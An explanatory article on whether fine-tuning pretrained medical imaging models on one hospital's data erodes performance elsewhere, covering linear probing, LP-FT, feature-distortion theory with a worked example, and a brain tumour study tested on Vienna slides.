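# Whether fine-tuning on single-site data makes pretrained medical imaging models less robust

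## Fine-tuning, its alternatives, and how robustness is compared

Fine-tuning trains a general-purpose neural network further on a new, usually smaller set of examples so that it performs one particular task. In medical imaging, the network is increasingly a pretrained model, also known as a foundation model, which developers train once on large, varied data and others reuse for many tasks. Reuse is attractive because expert labels are slow and expensive to produce, and privacy rules limit how much data hospitals can share. However, a model adapted to one hospital's images may then perform worse on images from other hospitals.

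Suppose a pathology department has 300 digitised slides of tumour tissue, each assigned by its pathologists to one of two tumour types, and wants a model that can do the same for new patients. Three hundred slides are too few to train a large network from scratch, so the department downloads a pretrained one, such as UNI, a pathology model. UNI's developers trained it on more than 100,000 slides without using diagnoses, through self-supervised learning. As *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains, the training signal in self-supervised learning comes from the images themselves; one common method hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them.

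The department gets an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The encoder has no output for "tumour type one" or "tumour type two", so the department must add a head, a small final layer that turns features into a prediction, and train it on the 300 slides. The rest of the comparison depends on whether the department also uses those slides to change the encoder.

### Which weights move

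Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the prediction for an image x as f(x) = v·g_B(x), where g is the encoder, B its weights, and v the weights of the head. Pretraining gives B its starting value, B₀. The methods differ in how they set B and v.

- Linear probing holds the encoder at B₀ and trains only a linear head.
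- Full fine-tuning starts from B₀ and updates every weight, in the encoder and the head alike. The head usually starts from random values.
- LP-FT trains the head alone first and then runs full fine-tuning from that trained head. All the weights move in the end, but the encoder starts to change only once the head is a sensible one, which on Kumar and colleagues' theory limits the distortion of the pretrained features.
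- Parameter-efficient tuning freezes nearly all the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added or selected ones. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a trainable low-rank matrix to frozen weight matrices, which in *LoRA* (2021) cut the number of trainable weights in the language model GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000.
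- Weight interpolation happens after fine-tuning. It averages the model before and after, weight by weight: θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α lies between 0 and 1. The best-known version is WiSE-FT, from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*.

The concern about full fine-tuning comes largely from work on everyday images. Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten pairs of image collections, training on one collection and testing on held-out images from the same source and on images from a different one. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on the familiar source and 59% on the unfamiliar one, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing. LP-FT did better than full fine-tuning by about 1 point on the familiar source and 10 points on the unfamiliar one.

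These results don't apply directly to hospitals. Some of the unfamiliar collections were sketches, or photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them, and a new slide scanner is probably a milder change. Where two collections closely resembled each other, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both.

According to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, developers often keep pathology encoders frozen to avoid overfitting small labelled sets, and because training an encoder end to end on gigapixel slides takes a great deal of memory. The same review reports that full fine-tuning typically performs best on the task at hand when there are enough labels. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking of frozen, parameter-efficient, partial and full updating. They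 write that updating more weights makes it easier for a small or homogeneous training set to distort features that were useful elsewhere, while updating fewer may leave a biased or badly matched encoder uncorrected.

The best method also depends on the amount of labelled data. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites a benchmark on skin-lesion images in which LoRA overtook full fine-tuning once the training set shrank to about 80% of its full size, while BitFit came out ahead only below 20%. A department with 300 slides and one with 30,000 could therefore reasonably choose different methods, even before considering performance at other hospitals.

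### Why one hospital's images are narrow

Slides from one department resemble one another in ways unrelated to tumours. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) lists sources of this resemblance. Technicians freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin, and each treatment leaves its own artefacts. Stain colour depends on the stain's formula and on how long the slide sits in it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and hospitals treat different patients.

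In an earlier review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) note that MRI varies a good deal between scanners and protocols, CT is more consistent, and ultrasound depends heavily on the operator.

Disease prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, can vary even more. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Part of the gap was real, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Part came from the labels, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology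 reports counted a case as positive more readily.

Together these traces form a site signature that a model can use to tell which hospital an image came from. Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital that submitted each slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive with contributions from many hospitals. Across six cancers, the networks' AUROC (defined below) was between 0.964 and 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adjusting the colours to a common standard lowered the scores only modestly. With chest radiographs, Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that radiographers place in the corner of the frame, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

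A hospital's signature does harm when it correlates with the diagnosis. If one hospital sends mostly aggressive tumours, its shade of stain predicts aggressive tumours, and a network can lower its training error by learning the shade. Howard and colleagues compare this to a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the wolf pictures. To measure the effect, they trained networks to predict 58 clinical and genetic characteristics twice, once with each hospital's slides spread over the training and test sets, and once with each hospital's slides all in one set or the other. Keeping hospitals apart lowered AUROC by 0.069 on average, but the drop varied widely. AUROC for predicting a breast cancer patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about chance, while AUROC for oestrogen receptor status, which has a visible basis in the tissue, barely changed.

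All of that concerns data pooled from several hospitals. In single-site data, a signature that is identical on every slide cannot separate one class from another, but signatures can also differ between departments of the same hospital. Zech and colleagues' network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient radiographs from its emergency-department ones without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed, and their pneumonia rates differed (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the reversal only when they later looked at the images by hand.

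Single-site data also leave out some variation. If all 300 slides have the same stain, training does not penalize a feature that works only under that stain. Full fine-tuning can reshape the encoder around such features. Linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged, but its head can still put weight on any site-specific features the encoder already produces, and encoders often produce them. In *Biased data, biased AI*, the features of a network pretrained on non-medical objects were enough to identify, with 70% accuracy, which of more than 140 hospitals had submitted a cancer slide. Accuracy was over 86% for a network of the same structure trained to classify cancers on slides from that archive.

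### Drop, erosion and internal gain

An internal test set consists of held-out images from the same source as the training data; machine-learning papers call such data in-distribution. An external cohort consists of images from a hospital or source that supplied no training data (out-of-distribution). With two models and two test sets there are four numbers, and people who talk about "robustness" may be subtracting any of them from any other. The differences that matter here are these:

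- The drop is one model's internal performance minus the same model's external performance.
- Erosion is external performance that is lower after fine-tuning than with the same pretrained model left frozen. The frozen model needs a head, so in practice the comparison is usually with linear probing on the same labelled images.
- An internal gain that does not carry over is an improvement from fine-tuning that appears on the internal test set and not on the external cohort.

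The invented accuracies below, in per cent, show how these can differ. The frozen model is the same throughout, and cases A, B and C are three possible outcomes of full fine-tuning.

| Model (invented figures) | Internal test set | External cohort | Drop | External difference from frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, trained linear head | 82 | 78 | 4 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, case A | 92 | 81 | 11 | +3 |
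| Full fine-tuning, case B | 92 | 78 | 14 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning, case C | 92 | 74 | 18 | −4 |

In case A, the fine-tuned model's performance drops almost three times as much as the frozen model's, but the fine-tuned model still performs better at the other hospital. Choosing the model with the smaller drop would therefore mean rejecting the better one. In case B, fine-tuning adds ten points at the home hospital and leaves performance elsewhere unchanged, though another hospital might wrongly expect to reach the same score of 92. Fine-tuning erodes performance at the other hospital only in case C.

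Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give a similar example, in which one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, even though it is slightly less accurate on the unfamiliar images. They therefore distinguish relative robustness from effective robustness. Relative robustness is the accuracy on the shifted test set with some intervention minus the accuracy without it, so erosion is negative relative robustness with fine-tuning as the intervention. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the shifted test set exceeds what its standard accuracy would predict, based on a line fitted through many ordinary models (78 in their work). A medical study of five or six models has too few points for such a line, which is one reason to prefer the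 simpler comparison with a frozen model.

A second reason is that the drop depends on the test set as well as the model. Zech and colleagues point out that external performance can be higher than internal performance, for instance if the outside hospital's images are clear cases with careful labels. Erosion compares two models on the same external images, so an easy or difficult cohort affects both.

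The researchers took networks pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned them on radiographs. A network trained at the NIH scored an AUROC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Both networks did worse at the other site, but the researchers did not run a frozen model for comparison, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning caused any of the loss.

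Concentrating the pneumonia cases at one hospital raised AUROC on internal test images but not at an outside hospital. The training sets combined NIH and Mount Sinai images and differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, AUROC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 at Indiana University, which supplied no training data. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, AUROC was 0.899 internally and 0.641 at Indiana. The internal rise is solid, but the external fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases among 3,807 radiographs and the confidence intervals for its two AUROCs overlap.

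A hospital that tests only on its own images cannot distinguish cases A, B and C, because all three score 92 on those images. Tuning the training settings more carefully does not solve this problem. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in settings such as the learning rate substantially altered accuracy on unfamiliar images, and that the best settings could not be identified from accuracy on familiar images.

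### The performance measures

Studies of fine-tuning use different measures, and the choice can change whether fine-tuning appears to reduce robustness. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, asked the organisers of 138 image-analysis competitions why they had chosen their measures. Organisers of 24% of the competitions cited common practice in the field.

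Accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly. It depends on prevalence. In a test set of 95 benign and 5 malignant lesions, a model that labels everything benign scores 95%. Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, corrects for this by calculating the share of correct answers in each class and averaging the results, so the same model scores 50%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to models that output a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off on each test set so that the model detected 95% of pneumonia cases. Their NIH-trained network then had an accuracy of 25.5% at the NIH and 47.6% at Mount Sinai, even though its AUROC was lower at Mount Sinai.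 The cut-off was so low that the network wrongly flagged most patients without pneumonia, and accuracy was higher at Mount Sinai because a smaller share of its patients did not have pneumonia.

AUROC can also be misleading. On pooled images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital even if its cut-off no longer suits the patients there. If accuracy falls on external data but AUROC does not, the model may therefore need a new cut-off, and the fall is weak evidence that fine-tuning damaged the features.

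Dice applies to segmentation, where the model outlines a structure pixel by pixel. It is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their areas, and runs from 0 to 1. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, warn against relying on it for very small structures. An outline that misses 20 pixels of a 1,000-pixel lesion scores 0.99, but one that misses 20 pixels of a 40-pixel lesion scores 0.67. If the outside hospital's patients tend to have smaller lesions, Dice can fall there even though the model's errors are no larger in pixels than at the original hospital.

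## Why fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

In case C of the invented table, full fine-tuning gains ten points at the home hospital but loses four elsewhere, even though the fine-tuned model starts from the same weights as the frozen one and fits the training images at least as well. The usual explanation is feature distortion, in which training changes the features of images that resemble the training images more than the features of other images, so a single head cannot suit both. Kumar and colleagues proved this in 2022 for a very small network.

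### The two-layer model

In their model, an image x is a list of d numbers. The encoder is a matrix B with k rows, which turns the image into k features, Bx. The head v is a list of k weights, and the prediction is v·Bx. They also make four assumptions.

- One rule gives the right answer at every site: y = v⋆·B⋆x, where B⋆ and v⋆ are the ideal encoder and head. Multiplied together they make a single list of weights w⋆, so y = w⋆·x.
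- The pretrained features are good. B₀ lies within a small distance ε of B⋆, ignoring rotations, which the head can undo.
- The training images cover only some directions. Together they span m dimensions out of d, with m smaller than d − k. The illustrative sizes are 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and 5,000 covered dimensions.
- The shift is large, meaning that external images vary in every direction, including the uncovered ones.

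A "direction" here is any pattern of change in the input. If every slide from a hospital has the same stain, no combination of those slides can reproduce a different stain, so a change of stain is a direction the slides don't cover.

Linear probing and full fine-tuning both minimise squared error here by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The head starts at random values or at zero.

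### A worked example

Suppose a model has two inputs and one feature, and the correct output is y = x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature weights, b = (1, 1), are already correct. The head is a single number v, so the model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Every training image comes from one hospital and has x = (1, 0) and y = 1. A patient at another hospital has x = (0, 1), and the correct output is also 1.

Linear probing can change only v. Its prediction for the training image is v, so training sets v = 1. For the external patient, it then predicts 1 × (0 + 1) = 1, which is correct.

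Under full fine-tuning the error on the training image is r = vb₁ − 1, and gradient flow moves the weights as follows:

- dv/dt = −2rb₁
- db₁/dt = −2rv
- db₂/dt = 0, because x₂ is zero in every training image

The rate of change of v² − b₁² is therefore 2v(−2rb₁) − 2b₁(−2rv) = 0, so v² − b₁² keeps its starting value. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and these two conditions determine where the weights stop.

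Suppose the head starts at v = 0. Then v² − b₁² = −1 throughout training. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. The model predicts vb₂ = 0.786 for the external patient. If the head starts at v = 2 instead, v² − b₁² = 3, and the same steps give v = 1.817, b₁ = 0.550 and an external prediction of 1.817.

LP-FT first trains the head alone, which gives v = 1. The error r is then zero, so every gradient is zero and the parameters don't change in the second stage.

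| Method | Final v | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Training image (truth 1) | External patient (truth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Full fine-tuning from v = 2 | 1.817 | 0.550 | 1 | 1 | 1.817 |
| LP-FT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four models fit the home hospital perfectly. Only the head needed correcting, but gradient flow made part of the correction in b₁, while b₂ stayed fixed because no training image could change it. Stopping early would not help, because the external prediction equals v throughout training, and v rises from 0 to 0.786 or falls from 2 to 1.817 without reaching 1.

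### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues proved that something similar happens in general. Under their assumptions, the external error of full fine-tuning has a floor at every moment of training:

√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L is the mean squared error on external images, and σ measures how much those images vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ compares the directions that the pretrained features respond to with the directions that the training images don't cover. If some feature or combination of features depends only on what the training images cover, cos θ is zero and the bound is uninformative. The head's starting error is φ, defined by φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|, where v₀ is the head before training. A head that starts at random or at zero is usually far from v⋆, which makes φ large.

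The proof supposes that at some moment the fine-tuned model is accurate on the external images, and derives a contradiction.

1. The gradient for B contains the training images as a factor, so it is zero in any direction that they lack. In uncovered directions the features are still the pretrained ones.
2. Those features are good. Accurate predictions from them require a head close to v⋆.
3. The head started far from v⋆, so it must have moved a long way. The matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant under gradient flow, just as v² − b₁² did above, so the features must have changed as well. They can have changed only in covered directions.
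4. A head close to v⋆ combined with altered features gives wrong predictions in covered directions. The external images vary in those directions too, so the model was not accurate on them after all.

In the worked example, a head that started at 0 would have to reach v = 1 to predict the external patient correctly. By then b₁ would be √2, and the model would predict 1.41 for the training image.

The lower bound can be well below the fine-tuned model's actual error. The theorem requires features of unit length, and rescaling b to (0.707, 0.707) to meet this requirement makes the correct head 1.414. Starting from v = 0, with ε = 0 and external images that vary equally in every direction (σ = 1), the bound is 0.24, while the error is 0.38. The bound also guarantees an error in only some uncovered directions. Kumar and colleagues conjectured that the error occurs in all of them but did not prove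 it.

The term −ε is needed because two errors can cancel. Suppose the pretrained feature in the example had been (1, 0.5), which undervalues x₂. Linear probing would still choose v = 1 and predict 0.5 for the external patient. Full fine-tuning from v = 2 would still end at v = 1.817 and, by luck, predict 0.91, which is much closer to the truth. Kumar and colleagues thought such cancellation very unlikely but could not rule it out.

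They also proved that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the external error of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of full fine-tuning. On internal data, full fine-tuning does better. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, no linear head on top of them fits the training data exactly, whereas full fine-tuning can repair the features in the directions that the hospital's images cover. The theory therefore predicts that this partial repair improves internal performance and worsens external performance.

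LP-FT aims to reduce φ by starting fine-tuning with a linearly probed head, which is close to v⋆. However, the proof covers only perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone has zero external error. Fine-tuning after linear probing can help only when the features are imperfect, and Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper bound on the error in that case. The evidence that LP-FT helps in practice therefore comes from experiments.

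### The ten benchmarks

Those experiments used six image datasets for training and ten shifted datasets for testing, none of them medical. The encoders were a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) pretrained in several ways and, for the ImageNet datasets, CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. The averages and three individual results, in per cent accuracy, were as follows.

| Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
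|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, average of six | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet (sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW (satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe) | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (close copy of the training source) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Linear probing was less accurate than full fine-tuning on two of the ten shifted datasets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 (69.7% against 71.5%), which closely copy their training sources. The theory does not predict that fine-tuning will reduce robustness when the shift is this small.

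Linear probing's average lead of 6.9 points comes mostly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) and ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier network had misclassified), which together account for 6.0 points. On the five other collections where linear probing won, it led by between 2.5 and 5.9 points. FMoW is probably the closest to the hospital problem, since the same kind of image comes from a different place. Linear probing led by 4.6 points there, but the fine-tuning result had a 90% confidence interval of ±3.5. On the internal FMoW images, full fine-tuning led by 7.4 points, so a user who cared only about North America would have chosen it.

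Kumar and colleagues also tested this explanation on Living-17, a set of animal photographs, by measuring how far full fine-tuning moved each image's features. The average distance was 0.0188 for internal images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference has the predicted sign, but it is small. In the two-layer model, features in uncovered directions do not move at all, but in the real network the features of shifted images moved almost as far as those of internal images. LP-FT had a much clearer effect, reducing the distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

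They then chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the shifted images, which a hospital could not do for a site it has no labels from. Average accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing, so overfitting to the home data explains only a small part of the gap.

On shifted Living-17 images, full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing, which keeps the encoder frozen, when the pretrained encoder was good, but better when the encoder was weaker. With MoCo-v2, fine-tuning scored 77.8% and linear probing 82.2%. With MoCo-v1, an older version whose accuracy on ImageNet was 10% worse, fine-tuning scored 71% and linear probing 66%.

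These 2022 results come from encoders of that time. They established that erosion can happen and that LP-FT can prevent it, but they don't show how large an effect to expect from a change of hospital.

### Later accounts of LP-FT

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, offered a second reason why LP-FT changes features so little, which is that linear probing makes the head's weights large. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network's output as changing linearly with its weights. In this approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the size of the head's weights, while the resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of that size. When the head's weights are large, a small change in the features is therefore enough to correct the output.

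The worked example gives the same result. A small correction to the output moves b₁ by v/(v² + b₁²) times the size of the correction. With b₁ = 1, this factor is 0.5 when the head v is 1 and about 0.1 when v is 10.

Linear probing enlarges the head because classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in correct answers. With the encoder frozen, only the head can grow to increase that confidence. In one of the text-classification tasks that Tomihari and Sato studied, the norm of the head (its overall size) was 0.78 both at the start and after full fine-tuning, but 31 after linear probing. When they rescaled the head before the second stage, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features.

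A large head worsens calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. On the same task, the largest gap between the two was 64% for LP-FT and 53% for full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by one constant fitted on validation data, reduced the gaps to 14% and 26%, respectively. It does not change accuracy or AUROC on a two-class task, so a study that reports only those measures would miss the calibration problem, which would affect a clinic that acts on the probabilities. Tomihari and Sato tested only language models, and their theory covers a single pass through the training data.

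Both explanations assume that the pretrained features are nearly sufficient for the task. When they are not, a fully trained head can keep them from adapting enough. According to *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023), some adaptation of the features helps in this case, and it is better to stop training the head before it converges, so that enough error remains to change the encoder.

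*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies the case in which the new task depends on a feature the model did not learn in pretraining. The network has one non-linear layer and m correct features from pretraining, and fine-tuning must learn one more. Linear probing cannot do this. LP-FT can, but in its first stage the head's weights on the old features shift to compensate for the missing one. When the second stage begins to learn the new feature, those weights have to move back, and the old features change too.

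In a simulation with 20 old features and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT did well for the first epochs (passes through the training data) and then deteriorated. It ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning but lower test error. Two other methods preserved the old features and learned the new one: using a much smaller learning rate for the encoder than for the head, and L2-SP, which penalizes the distance between the encoder's weights and their pretrained values. Both needed many more epochs.

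This conflicts with the Living-17 measurements, where LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less than full fine-tuning did. Kumar and colleagues also found on Living-17 that LP-FT beat both explicit regularisation and a higher learning rate for the head. The most likely reason for the conflict is that an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs already has the features for telling animals apart, whereas the simulation lacks a necessary feature by design. For a hospital, the choice between LP-FT and training the encoder slowly may depend on whether the diagnosis needs a feature that the pretrained model lacks. There is no simple way to know this in advance, but a linear probe that scores poorly on the hospital's own test set is a warning sign.

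Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed a simpler linear network in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They found that the relative size of the weights in different layers at the start of pretraining also affects whether fine-tuning later reuses the pretrained features, refines them or largely ignores them. A department that downloads a pretrained encoder cannot control those starting weights.

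### LP-FT on medical images

*Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024) compared eight strategies on eight medical classification tasks, which covered chest and limb radiographs, brain MRI, breast histology, skin lesions and surgical video. It used three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Across the 24 combinations of task and network, LP-FT improved on full fine-tuning in 14, gradual unfreezing from the last layers to the first in 11, L2-SP in 7 and linear probing in 2.

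Davila and colleagues scored every model on test images from the same dataset as its training images, and they list the lack of an external cohort among the study's limitations. Their comparison therefore bears on the theory's claim about internal performance but does not test whether fine-tuning erodes performance on external data.

The internal results fit the prediction. Full fine-tuning usually beat linear probing, sometimes by a lot. For recognising surgical instruments with a ResNet-50, mean average precision (a score that rewards ranking the right images first) was 83.6 for full fine-tuning, 84.5 for LP-FT and 50.2 for linear probing. Features learned from everyday photographs were evidently a poor basis for that task, so the assumption of good features fails even before the model is tested at a second hospital.

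The count of wins also depends on the measure. The counts of 14 and 2 match the published scores if the skin-lesion dataset is scored by accuracy, which is a weak measure there because only 1.8% of the images showed a melanoma. If it is scored by AUROC instead, the totals become 13 for LP-FT and 3 for linear probing, and linear probing was far better than full fine-tuning on that dataset for two of the three networks (85.4 against 73.5, and 86.1 against 71.3). Many of the margins were also small. The histology test set had 40 images, so each image accounted for 2.5 points of accuracy.

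### Assumptions that a medical model may break

The theory applies only when the pretrained features are good, and their quality varies among medical models. Some pathology encoders group slides by hospital more than by disease. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), for instance, the clusters formed by one encoder's features partly matched the medical centre but did not match the presence of metastasis at all. Preserving such features may not be worthwhile.

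In recordings of brain activity, the effect of full fine-tuning can depend heavily on the pretrained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning did worse than a frozen encoder with a trained head in 28 of 109 conditions. One model, EEGPT, did worse with full fine-tuning in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average across all of its conditions, while another, CBraMod, did better in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. The researchers attribute the losses to feature distortion, but they did not test that explanation by running LP-FT or any other remedy.

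A change of hospital may also be too small a shift for linear probing to beat full fine-tuning. A new scanner from the same manufacturer could resemble the step from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, where full fine-tuning beat linear probing by almost ten points. A new stain protocol, or a population with a different mix of disease, might be closer to the larger shifts. The theory gives no threshold that a hospital could use to tell which case it faces.

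Training data covers more directions, leaving less room for distortion, when the site has several scanners or the training procedure randomly alters slide colours. Very small training sets may not cover even their own hospital's variation. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work on everyday images in which linear probing could do better on internal test data with very few examples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. The department with 300 slides of two tumour types is probably past that point.

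The assumption that one rule determines the labels at every site is perhaps the least realistic. In the two-layer model, misleading cues never help predict the training labels. In hospitals they can, as with Mount Sinai's two departments. Linear probing then loses its theoretical advantage, because its head can also use features that identify the site. Labelling rules can also differ between hospitals, and choosing which weights to train cannot correct that.

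Finally, the proof relies on a conserved quantity, which requires the same learning rate for the head and the encoder, no penalty on the size of the weights, and plain gradient steps. The last condition excludes Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Medical studies often violate at least one of these conditions. Distortion can still occur in those studies, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, and the amount of distortion has to be measured in experiments.

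## Brain tumour slides: trained in Japan, tested in Vienna

The most direct measurement in medical imaging of robustness lost to fine-tuning comes from Enda, Oda and colleagues (2025), *Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models*. They adapted the pathology model UNI to brain tumour slides from Hokkaido University in Sapporo, using either linear probing or full fine-tuning, then tested both versions on slides from Vienna. On the Hokkaido slides, macro recall was 0.88 with linear probing and 0.87 with fine-tuning. On the Vienna slides, it fell to 0.75 and 0.71 respectively. A doctoral thesis on the same experiments, Enda (2026), *Studies on Brain Tumor Histopathological Image Analysis Using Machine Learning Models*, adds detail on the data and training.

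### The tumours and the two archives

The models had to recognise five tumour types. Three of them, glioblastoma, astrocytoma and oligodendroglioma, are gliomas, the most common malignant tumours that start in the adult brain. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has separated these three mainly by their genetics (Hewitt, Löffler and colleagues, 2023, *Direct image to subtype prediction for brain tumors using deep learning*). Astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas carry a mutation in an IDH gene (IDH-mutant), and glioblastomas do not (IDH-wildtype). Oligodendrogliomas have also lost one arm each of chromosomes 1 and 19. Laboratory tests detect these genetic differences, but a model given only a stained slide has to infer them from how the tissue looks.

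The fourth type is lymphoma of the central nervous system, and the fifth is metastasis, a tumour that has spread from another organ. Surgeons usually remove gliomas, whereas lymphoma calls for chemotherapy and for avoiding surgical damage to the brain. Enda and colleagues therefore also scored a coarser task that merges the three glioma types into one class.

The Hokkaido set has 254 cases from 2016 to 2023: 66 glioblastomas, 26 astrocytomas, 24 oligodendrogliomas, 52 lymphomas, 81 metastases and 5 samples of normal brain from autopsies. One university pathology department diagnosed all of them, but the patients probably came from several hospitals, because the paper credits four neurosurgeons with contributing cases and three of them work at other hospitals in Sapporo. The paper does not state where the slides were stained. According to Enda's thesis, the staining is fairly uniform from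 case to case, so the set still counts as single-site data in the sense that it comes from one source, though it may be a little more varied than one hospital's own archive.

The external cohort comes from the Digital Brain Tumour Atlas, available for download on the European platform EBRAINS. Roetzer-Pejrimovsky, Moser and colleagues (2022) built it from the tumour bank of the Medical University of Vienna and describe it in *The Digital Brain Tumour Atlas, an open histopathology resource*. The atlas holds 3,115 slides of 126 tumour types from 1995 to 2019, and at least two neuropathologists checked the diagnosis on every slide. Enda and colleagues used 698 cases: 265 glioblastomas, 151 astrocytomas, 176 oligodendrogliomas, 47 metastases and 59 lymphomas. Repeated download failures prevented them from using more glioblastomas. Both archives used Hamamatsu scanners, which removes one common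 source of difference between hospitals.

### Training

The researchers selected tumour areas on each slide by eye and cut them into small square images called patches. They trained the model on up to 500 patches per case. The model classified each patch, and the most frequent class became the diagnosis for the case.

The researchers compared UNI, which has about 303 million weights, with three older or more general encoders. CTransPath is an earlier pathology model a tenth of UNI's size. ViT-L has the same architecture as UNI but was pretrained on everyday photographs, as was ResNet-RS 50, a convolutional network. They also tested Prov-GigaPath, a pathology model with 1.1 billion weights, but only with a frozen encoder, because fine-tuning it needed more memory than they had. UNI is therefore the only recent pathology model in the study that they both probed and fine-tuned.

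To get internal scores, the researchers divided the Hokkaido cases into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every group had served as the test set. This gave five trained versions of each model, and they tested all five on the Vienna cases. Training stopped when the loss on the held-out group had not improved for five epochs. Because the internal scores came from that same group, they may be slightly high for both methods.

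### Scores at home and in Vienna

The macro recalls at 500 patches per case were as follows.

| Encoder | Hokkaido, probed | Hokkaido, fine-tuned | Vienna, probed | Vienna, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.88 | – | 0.73 | – |
| CTransPath | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ViT-L (photographs) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-RS 50 (photographs) | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

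UNI's result meets the definition of erosion. It resembles case C in the invented table, except that fine-tuning brought no clear gain on the Hokkaido data to offset the loss. The fine-tuned version classified slightly more Hokkaido patches correctly (94% against 93%) but fewer cases (231 against 234 of 254).

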